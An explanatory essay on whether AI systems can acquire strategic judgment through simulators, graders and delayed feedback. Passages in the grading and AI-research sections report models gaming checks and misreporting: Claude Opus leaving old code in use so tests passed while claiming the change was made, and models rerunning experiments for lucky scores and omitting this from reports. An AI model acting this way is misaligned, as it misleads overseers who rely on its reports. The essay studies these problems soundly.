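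The developer blames much of this on the model's limited view of the game. A person sees the whole map at a glance, but the model receives only the information it requests, so it misses any threat its requests don't cover. That can't be the full explanation, because in another game France spread its religion for 76 turns even though the model had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

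A model advising a councillor would face a similar problem, because it too would read only the documents it was given or thought to look for. Knowledge of politics would not be enough either. GPT-5 correctly answered 99% of the 3,497 multiple-choice questions that the same developer had earlier written on British legislation and parliamentary procedure. A simulator could in principle reward the habit of checking, since a model that looked for slow threats would lose fewer games.

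### Simulated markets and voters

Reed thinks that only putting AI to work in the real economy will generate the missing data, and would regard all these simulators as poor substitutes. A simulator can teach the wrong strategy if its developer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, each of whom buys one item for $10 that costs the shop $6, so it makes $4,000. A developer builds a simulator in which 10% of customers leave if the price rises to $11. The model learns to raise the price, because 900 customers at a profit of $5 each bring in $4,500. But if 30% of real customers would leave, the shop will make only $3,500. Practising a million times in the simulator makes the model more certain of the wrong answer, because the simulator's only evidence about customers is the developer's guess.

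As a partial remedy, the developer could give each simulated shop a different share of customers who leave when the price rises. Always raising the price would then be a bad policy, and the model would do best by trying the higher price on a few customers first. It would learn how to find out what customers do, and that skill may carry over to real shops even if none of the simulated ones is accurate. Gemini 4 Argon did much the same when it protected two restaurants and watched what the other four did. The remedy works only for decisions that can be tested on a small scale, which rules out a councillor's decision to break with the party leadership.

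Language models could play the customers, rivals or voters, so nobody would have to write rules for their responses. But the models do not reliably behave like people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier comparison between language models and national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The paper also describes a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was catastrophic against hostile opponents, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents. The best strategy in such a game depends on who else is playing, so a model trained against other models might learn to expect the wrong kind of opponent.

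*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses alarming headlines about experiments with simulated nuclear crises. War on the Rocks, which published the article, argues that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that underlies conflict. The same objection applies to optimistic results. If a model learned to end simulated crises peacefully, that would be weak evidence that it could calm a real government.

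Simulated voters have the same weakness, and they also go out of date. In an example from Harvard's Ash Center, a model imitated public opinion incorrectly because its training data ended in September 2021, while the people it was imitating answered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The researchers expect models that read current news to overcome this. News would help with opinions that people already hold, but a strategist also needs to know how voters would react to events that have not happened yet.

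Claudio Novelli, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *here come the synthetic voters*, says the use of simulated focus groups should depend on the risk. A party could use them for internal brainstorming, but it should not rely on them to decide whether to enter an alliance. That is sensible for a party today, but for a developer it means that simulated voters are least trustworthy for the choices that are hardest to learn from real outcomes.

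### Does any of it transfer?

There is almost no evidence yet that strategic skills learned in these simulators carry over to real organisations. Chen and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tested existing models without training them. Bansal and colleagues trained a model and tested it on an unfamiliar business, but that business was also simulated and followed the same rules as the others.

Their simulator is probably more realistic about demand, prices and the daily routine than about how customers react to short deliveries. They fitted hourly demand to public retail data, took price differences from government reports and checked the routine with wholesalers. But they set the rule for customers' reactions themselves, and if real restaurants are more forgiving, a buyer trained in this simulator will spend too much on protecting them from short deliveries. They also kept only the delayed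 effects that substantially changed profit, dropping weaker ones such as a gradual loss of walk-in shoppers.

Reed also objects that developers build training environments one at a time, citing the company Mechanize, which describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure in a leading model. If strategy needs a separate simulator for every industry and every kind of election, progress will be slow. Bansal and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging, because keeping a commitment is useful in many businesses, but the team did not test whether the trained model had become any more consistent outside wholesale buying.

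A direct test would not be difficult for a task like theirs. A supermarket chain could let the trained model order fruit and vegetables for 25 of its 50 stores, chosen at random, let the untrained model order for the rest, and compare waste, shortages and profit after one quarter. If the model had instead practised choosing sites for new stores, the test would take a year or two. If a political party trained a model on simulated careers, the test would take as long as a real career. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay in the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

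## Can graders score a strategy before its outcome?

A developer with no realistic simulator and no time to wait for outcomes can have people or other AI models grade the plan. An experienced campaign manager could read the councillor's eight-year plan in an hour, and a language model could do so in seconds. Training on their grades avoids the delay, and the developer can collect as many grades as it can afford. But this approach works only if the plans that get high grades also tend to succeed.

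### Turning an opinion into a reward

One method uses a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for the councillor's plan might cover whether the costs fit the budget, whether the plan includes a prediction of the party leaders' response, and whether it includes a fallback for losing the first election. The grader gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each item, and the reward is the share of available points that the plan earns.

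Graders often find it easier to choose between two plans than to give one plan a score. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use such preferences in the group method. The grader compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = comparisons won / (answers in the group − 1)

In a group of four, a plan that beats two of the other three earns a reward of 0.67. Since every comparison has one winner, the rewards always average 0.5. Four terrible plans can therefore produce as strong a signal as four excellent ones, and the rewards don't show that the terrible plans would all fail.

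A grader can also reward individual steps, which helps with credit assignment. For example, a campaign manager reading the record of a negotiation might mark the opening offer as a mistake and a later concession as the decisive move.

### Step rewards for negotiations and forecasts

*EPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to advise another model during conversations in which each side had a private goal. The adviser suggested a strategy at every turn, and the other model wrote the message. After each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o used the transcript and the final score to label some suggestions as critical. Those suggestions received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0. The table shows how fully the speakers achieved their goals in the hardest scenarios when GPT-4o wrote their messages.

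| Adviser | Goal completion, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.27 |
| Untrained | 6.50 |
| Trained to imitate examples | 6.76 |
| Trained with step rewards | 7.20 |
| Trained with step rewards and self-play | 7.78 |

GPT-4o also gave these scores, so the adviser may partly have learned what GPT-4o rates highly. The results were more modest on simulated household chores, where success does not depend on a model's rating. On unfamiliar variations of the chores, GPT-4o scored 38.1 without an adviser, 44.1 with one trained by imitation and 46.6 with one trained on step rewards.

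This method still requires waiting for the outcome, because GPT-4o needed the final score to pick out the critical steps. A grader shown who won may also give high marks to whatever the winner did, which is the bias Denrell found in people's accounts of business decisions.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, used a rubric that needs no outcome. They first examined 150 attempts by AI systems to forecast 30 open questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Attempts with reasoning errors picked the correct outcome about as often as those without. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. But some of the errors they marked may do little harm to forecasts, which would be a reason to doubt the rubric. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

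They then trained an open model with 35 billion parameters to research a question in stages. After each stage, the model recorded its evidence and current probability and discarded the raw search results. GLM-5.2, another language model, graded each stage on up to 15 criteria, such as whether the sources were reliable and whether the evidence justified changing the probability. A stage with an invented fact or another serious violation earned −1. The researchers tried both the group method and PPO, an older method that also learns a value function. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

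| Version of the model | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| One grade per attempt, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| One grade per attempt, group method | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Notes and imitation training, no grades | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then a grade per stage, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then a grade per stage, group method | 0.176 | 0.160 |

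The best version also beat the much larger models in the comparison, including GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 on ForecastBench and 0.205 on Polymarket. It did not beat the market's probabilities, which scored 0.134.

Grading each stage seems to have helped PPO a great deal. But the models graded this way also had the notes and the imitation training, so the grades may not explain all of the improvement. With the group method, grading each stage instead of the whole attempt made almost no difference.

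### When is it easier to criticise a plan than to write one?

The forecasting results suggest that a grader does not have to plan better than the model it helps train. GLM-5.2 scored 0.174 when it forecast the Polymarket questions itself (lower is better). The best model trained on its grades had already reached 0.162 through the notes and imitation training, and it scored 0.147 after training on the grades. It may be easier to notice that a forecaster has changed a probability without good reason than to forecast well.

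The same is true of some mistakes in strategy. A grader who could never write a winning plan can still see that a plan budgets the same money twice, misses a registration deadline or ignores the leaders' most obvious reply. Suppose 60% of a model's plans contain a visible mistake and succeed 10% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. A grader who spots only these mistakes can raise the overall success rate from 18% to 30%.

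To get beyond 30%, the grader must choose between plans with no visible mistakes, which requires much the same judgment as planning. For example, to decide whether the councillor should break with the leaders in the third year or the fifth, the grader has to estimate how allies would react in each case. Checking a campaign plan line by line, as a reader would check a mathematical proof, cannot establish that it will work.

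*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of its examples is a strategic task, dividing resources between research directions. As with a biased wargame referee, more grading does not help if the graders share an error, such as overrating television advertising.

### Passing a check and being good

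In software, researchers can measure how much a quick check misses by having experienced programmers review the same work. In August 2025, METR had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed tests that the projects' programmers had written. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes. The four of these that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, mostly because they lacked adequate tests of their own, documentation or proper formatting.

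A larger comparison followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that had entered the projects years before. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

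The newest model in that comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models could not revise their work after feedback, which programmers normally do. The gap may be smaller for current systems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models slowed experienced ones down. Tests can also reject good solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out, programmers often write them to validate one specific change.

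Neither METR study shows that training on tests caused the gap, though rewarding a model only for passing tests does not encourage it to write documentation. Developers can discover the problem in software by asking a maintainer, but if they use a rubric to train a model to write campaign plans, they may have nobody to ask who can reliably tell which high-scoring plans would work.

### Work that looks better than it is

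The work itself can also mislead graders. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. The models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. He once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program runs its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. In its summary, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the requested change, it said no.

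Greenblatt's impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check. Greenblatt suspects the main cause is how developers grade such work in training.

Using a second AI system as a reviewer helped, but reviewers were sometimes misled by the write-ups into believing that a failed task had succeeded. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. The reviewers' ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

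*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mainly on Greenblatt's own experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, on tasks chosen to push them to their limits. In the LessWrong discussion, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" objected to the essay's mood but not to its specific claims. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Choosing between two sound campaign plans is such a task.

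A simple model shows when this kind of grading becomes harmful. Suppose a plan's grade is its true quality plus its persuasiveness, both of which follow a bell curve, and a developer keeps the highest-graded of sixteen plans. On average:

gain in quality = 1.77 × covariance of quality and grade / standard deviation of grade

The covariance measures how much quality and grade vary together, and 1.77 is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of sixteen random draws exceeds the mean. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of quality.

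| How persuasiveness varies | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|
| As much as quality, and independently of it | 1.25 |
| Twice as much as quality, and independently of it | 0.79 |
| Twice as much as quality, with a correlation of −0.6 | −0.22 |

A grader who is easily swayed can still be useful, as long as persuasive plans are no worse than others. The danger is a negative correlation between persuasiveness and quality, which could arise if honest plans admit their risks and poor ones hide them. In the last row, the developer would do better to pick a plan at random, and choosing from a thousand plans would make the result worse. The cheating attempts Greenblatt describes are an example, because they achieved less and looked better. Training can also create such a correlation, because it rewards whatever raises the grade, including hiding risks.

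### Testing graders against later results

To test a grader, a developer needs tasks that are real, are too hard for people to judge directly, and have known answers. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike explains in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* why few tasks meet all three conditions. Decisions with delayed results can meet them, because the grader can judge each decision before its result provides the answer.

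Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran such a test on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more. A group of 346 managers also predicted which projects would raise more, each contributing to one combined ranking, and three investors with MBAs each ranked all 30. Each ranking's score was its correlation with the final result, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, the managers' combined ranking 0.19, and the investors between 0.04 and 0.45.

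So a developer shouldn't assume that experienced people are the best graders. But with only 30 projects, the lead over the best investor could be luck (a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time between equally good judges). The correlation also doesn't show how well each judge's top picks did, which matters most to an investor. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. These results arrived quickly and measured only how much money the projects raised, so they don't show which projects became good businesses.

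Model graders did worse in a test on research ideas. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 100 ideas after searching the scientific literature published before June 2023 and 100 without searching. Jiang looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the next 30 months, and scored each idea by the citations and place of publication of its most successful match. The search-based ideas scored 2.5 times as high on average as the others. A model grader rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the search-based ideas, those it rated as more novel tended to score lower against the later papers (a correlation of −0.29).

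The measure itself may cause some of that negative correlation, because a highly original idea is less likely to resemble a paper somebody else published. Jiang acknowledges that the measure favours conformity. The result is still a reason to be wary of training on a model's impression of novelty, since there is no evidence here that higher ratings predicted more successful research.

### Learning taste from citations

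A developer can train a grader on delayed results instead of relying on its existing taste. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model.

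Accuracy also rose on papers from 2025, after the training period, from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. Fame might explain some of the improvement, since well-known researchers attract citations whatever they write, but gains of 8 to 12 points remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic or covered similar topics.

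Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge trained on citations to reward another model for proposing research ideas. A panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When a judge with no citation training provided the reward instead, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from training against a model's opinion at all. This weakens the evidence that citations can teach taste, as does the panel's being made up of models.

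Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found a similar pattern in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. They trained a grader to sort ideas into five levels of citations per year, given the research goal. It chose the right level 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and 20% for random guessing. They trained the grader and the model that proposed ideas on separate sets of papers, which reduces the risk that the proposing model exploits papers the grader has memorised. The share of the proposing model's ideas that AI judges rated as impactful rose from 31% to 52%. Training it to imitate the ideas in real papers had lowered the share to 27%.

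Both projects show that a grader can learn from slow results and then give immediate scores, so developers wait for outcomes before training instead of after every attempt. They give much weaker evidence that the proposed ideas are better, because nobody carried them out. Citations also measure what other researchers take up, which can depend on fashion as well as merit. A grader that is accurate on papers people wrote may be less accurate on ideas a model wrote to score well, so the developer would need to carry out some of those ideas and check the results.

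Political strategy has no archive of two million comparable plans. But testing a grader takes far less data than training one, because every pair of plans tests the same grader, even if nobody tries either plan again. By the earlier calculation, about 190 independent pairs of past campaigns would be enough to distinguish a grader that picks the more successful one 60% of the time from one that guesses. A party could assemble that many from local elections the model has not read about. It would also have to check that the grader was judging the plans, not just recognising the stronger candidate. Comparing two campaigns by the same politician would help, much as Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, though the politician may have been better known the second time.

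## Can strategic judgment come without strategic outcomes?

A developer might hire a campaign manager to grade plans, but that manager has probably followed no more than a dozen political careers from start to finish. If such people have good strategic judgment, they must have learned it from something other than thousands of strategic outcomes, and a model might do the same. If they don't, the shortage of outcomes limits people as well as models, and a model would need less judgment to match them.

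### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both. Some can recognise a dangerous infection in a premature baby before blood tests detect it, because they see many babies and soon find out which ones were ill. Kahneman and Klein thought that stock pickers and long-term political forecasters lack reliable cues.

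An environment can contain a lot of luck and still be learnable. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success even though they often fail. Election campaigns may well be another example. If so, the councillor's main problem would be too little practice, since nobody runs an eight-year campaign often enough to learn which early signs matter.

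Kahneman and Klein also warned that people are often skilled at only part of their job, and that their confidence is a poor guide to which part. A councillor who has addressed hundreds of meetings may sense within a minute that a room is hostile. The same councillor may have no special ability to judge when to break with the party leaders, yet feel just as sure of that judgment.

Plentiful feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and applies to later decisions, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, so he probably infected them himself. Each correct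 prediction made him more confident, and seeing more patients would not have corrected him. Party leaders could make a similar mistake if they give the safest seats to the candidates they consider talented, because those candidates will usually win whether or not they are talented.

### Political experts and superforecasters

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, these estimates were roughly as accurate as random guessing and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. Specialists forecast no better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields.

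A model with very little judgment could therefore match the average expert of that period. But experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Tetlock's later work found much better forecasters. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers. Each year they called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of superforecasters kept that rank the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected by luck alone. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away.

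Some of this skill can be taught without any outcomes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of instruction improved volunteers' accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. The instruction covered general habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before, and contained nothing about how the tournament's questions would turn out. It still helped with questions on many different subjects. This is good evidence that written advice can improve judgment, but the improvement is modest, and the superforecasters also had a lot of practice on questions that mostly resolved within a year.

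*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, by Tetlock and colleagues, found some evidence of skill over much longer periods. It scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Nobody can have practised 25-year forecasts often enough to learn from the results, so the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons must have come from something else, perhaps knowledge of what a weapons programme requires.

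### Is leadership a general skill?

Leaders also have to make decisions and carry them out, and people agree less about whether they have a skill at all. Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish army's test scores as evidence that leaders don't need exceptional intelligence, and compare those scores with what each occupation earns.

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings, in kronor |
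|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Companies could be wrong not to hire cleverer people, but Barak and Edelman think this unlikely given how much the companies pay. They add that leadership talent doesn't seem to transfer well, since Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple.

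Vanessa Kosoy replied that it would take much more evidence to show that business acumen, charisma and military genius don't exist. Kosoy thinks the example of Jobs proves little, because a brilliant mathematician can also prove one theorem and get nowhere with the next. Results depend on circumstances as well as talent, especially when rivals are talented too, but a large enough gap in talent can still decide a contest.

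The Swedish scores are compatible with both positions. Suppose leadership is a real ability that has a correlation of only 0.25 with the army's test, and companies choose the best leader in a thousand people. The top thousandth average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in leadership, so the chosen leaders would average 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84, standard deviations above the mean on the test, which is almost exactly the figure for large companies. So leadership may be a rare skill that the test hardly measures, in which case a model's high exam scores would be weak evidence of its ability to lead. It is hard to settle the matter from executives' results, because so much of the variation in them may be luck.

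Intelligence also helps more with some parts of leadership than others. Barak and Edelman doubted that it helps much with persuasion, which they compared to getting a dog to give up a bone. The experiments in which AI models changed more minds than champion debaters did are evidence against that view, at least for short text conversations.

### What the written record leaves out

People also learn from what others have written down. Barak and Edelman point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years and several scientific revolutions to discover, and that universities now teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A model that had read every political history could acquire centuries of strategic experience in the same way, without waiting for any outcomes, if the explanations in those histories were as well tested as the theories in physics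 textbooks. They may not be, because a politician writing a memoir can explain a victory without having to test the explanation.

Reed's more basic objection is that most texts about a task don't record anyone performing it. They describe it, comment on it or give advice. Code is the programmer's work itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. But Reed doubts that perfectly predicting Robert Caro's political biographies would enable a model to become president, because they are only about the work. He compares training a model on books about strategy to training AlphaZero, the chess program, on chess commentary instead of games.

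Reed suggests a test with Dominion, a popular card game about which players have published a lot of advice. He says Claude writes about the game convincingly but doesn't play it very well, because training rewarded advice that looked good rather than strategies that won. He reports no measurements, so this is more a plausible example than a result. The test would be easy to run and would distinguish knowledge of strategy from skill at using it.

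The comparison with chess commentary somewhat understates what history books contain. Commentary on a chess game normally includes the moves, and political histories also record many political moves, such as votes, letters and changes of alliance. Some records also capture the reasoning behind decisions before anyone knew the result. President Kennedy secretly taped his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, and the published transcripts show them arguing over an air strike and a blockade. A model trained on these transcripts learns from actual deliberation, without the hindsight that Denrell found in accounts of business. But such records are rare, because people who plan a betrayal or a takeover usually avoid writing it down.

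Reed also argues that making models learn more from each example would not help where there is no data, because even a tenfold improvement would give them nothing to learn from. He asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human work to get as far as they have, and he thinks most other tasks are now where programming would have been without the internet.

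Some of the missing data can't exist until somebody acts. Reed takes this point from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets bring out knowledge no central planner could collect. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and party members may not know how they would react to a split until it happens. Reed therefore thinks even an extremely intelligent system could not simulate a market it had never dealt with. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, where the strategy he spends weeks preparing becomes useless about five minutes in.

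Human strategists don't have this information either. Every game of Twilight Imperium has a winner, even though none of the players could foresee how it would go. Reed's argument from Hayek is a strong reason to expect an isolated AI system to make mistakes when it first deals with real customers or voters, but a weaker reason to expect it to make more mistakes than a person would.

### From small decisions to large ones

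Wei Dai writes in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that high-level strategy is continuous with levels that are easier to train. This suggests a way around the missing records. A model could learn from thousands of pricing decisions, then from hundreds of product launches, and apply what it learned to decisions about a whole company's future.

This would work for skills that decisions at every level require, such as predicting how a competitor will react or noticing that a plan depends on one supplier, but not for skills needed only at the top. Kahneman and Klein warn that a person can be expert in one part of a job and no better than a beginner in another. The model trained on onion orders is a discouraging case, because it got better at ordering onions while the profit of the whole business fell.

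A commenter on Dai's post expected less difficulty, thinking that good strategic advice might require only better general reasoning. Another expected strategic competence to improve largely in step with models' general abilities. Two earlier results partly support them. General models were far better than a group of managers at ranking Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise, and systems built on general models have caught up with professional forecasters. As far as is publicly known, this took little or no training on those tasks. However, both tasks tested prediction and did not require a model to come up with a strategy.

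Models may also struggle to apply what they have learned to new situations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". The most recent models came out a year later, but people still seem to need far fewer examples than models do.

Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker who reads or hears ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, while they expected future models to train on about a trillion. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take the worker 500,000 years (their essay says 5 million, apparently by mistake). They conclude that a model will gain most of its abilities in training and comparatively little from experience on the job. But by the same figures, people become competent at their jobs with very little data. If developers found out how people do this, a model might learn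 a lot from a few outcomes.

### Learning on the job

A model that kept learning while in use could also combine the experience of all its users. If ten thousand councillors used the same system, it could learn from ten thousand careers, whereas a human adviser would see a dozen. The careers would still take years, and a national swing against one party would affect many of them at once, but the system would have much more evidence to learn from than any human adviser has had.

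In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, a huge bottleneck for AI. Reed doubts that AI systems working inside a data centre could remove this bottleneck by themselves. To decide which of two learning methods is better, they would need to test both on a varied set of real problems from outside the data centre.

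One commenter on Reed's essay thought this would delay progress without stopping it. The commenter expected companies to deploy AI first in industries where that is easy, perhaps starting with online software services, and managers there to supply feedback. The feedback from each industry would make models a little better at unfamiliar work. Reed could accept most of this, since he argues only that deployment has to come first. The disagreement is over how many industries a model must work in before it can manage in one it has never seen.

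### Judgment in AI research

AI research is a useful place to look for judgment that developers did not train directly. Like a strategist, a researcher decides which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them, but finds out within days whether an experiment worked. People still make most of these decisions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems write code and run experiments at AI companies, while people set the research priorities and judge which results to follow up.

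*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI used a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the paper on that method.

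On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. It seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

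Slow feedback can't explain this failure, because the models could measure their progress throughout and start again as often as their computing resources allowed. So even if developers solved the problem of delayed feedback, the models' judgment about what to try might remain weak. The repeated experiments also show a risk for strategy, because a model that learns to look for lucky results when scores are noisy would find plenty of them in business and politics.

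The test is weaker evidence about judgment than the poor results suggest. Newer models that already knew the human method still did not match it, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck as well as having one. However, one of these models, Fable 5.1, started to build the right method and abandoned it after several bad results, which does look like poor judgment. The test also compared the models with a human success, since researchers publish the methods that work. Most human teams with 3,000 hours of computing would presumably not have produced a method as good. The test covered only one task, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

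Similarly, when the AI company Prime Intellect let models run their own research projects, none produced a fundamentally new method. But the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, so this kind of judgment is poorer in some models than in others.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence from November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly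 below it.

That is fast progress on a task that can't be checked automatically. It suggests that judgment can improve along with general ability, although some of the improvement may come from the companies' undisclosed training on similar tasks. An expert can read and judge a test design in an afternoon, so even this task has much better feedback than a political career. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

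### Patel's change of mind

Patel used to be sceptical about training on checkable tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that companies were training models in one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He thought this approach would be doomed if a system that learned as people do were close.

Eleven months later, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* gives progress in mathematics as a major reason. In 2024, models could solve almost none of the problems in a high-school competition. By the autumn of 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding new fields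 of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

He thinks this matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand, and value a proof partly for the new ideas it leads to, whereas AI companies mainly want training to work better, which they can measure. A system that persistently tried combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable to them, even if it never produced a deep idea of its own.

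None of this is direct evidence about strategy. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, but he describes a two-step route to strategic judgment. AI systems first get very good at AI research, and then they discover better ways of learning, which make their successors good at everything else. To support the second step, he notes that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images as well. They also developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and people now use them for many other kinds of work.

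Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure of progress before AI systems can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replied with several measures of general ability, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. New games would also address part of Reed's objection, because they supply varied problems without any deployment. But they are kind environments in Hogarth's sense, with quick and accurate feedback, so a learning method that works well on them may still do badly in politics.

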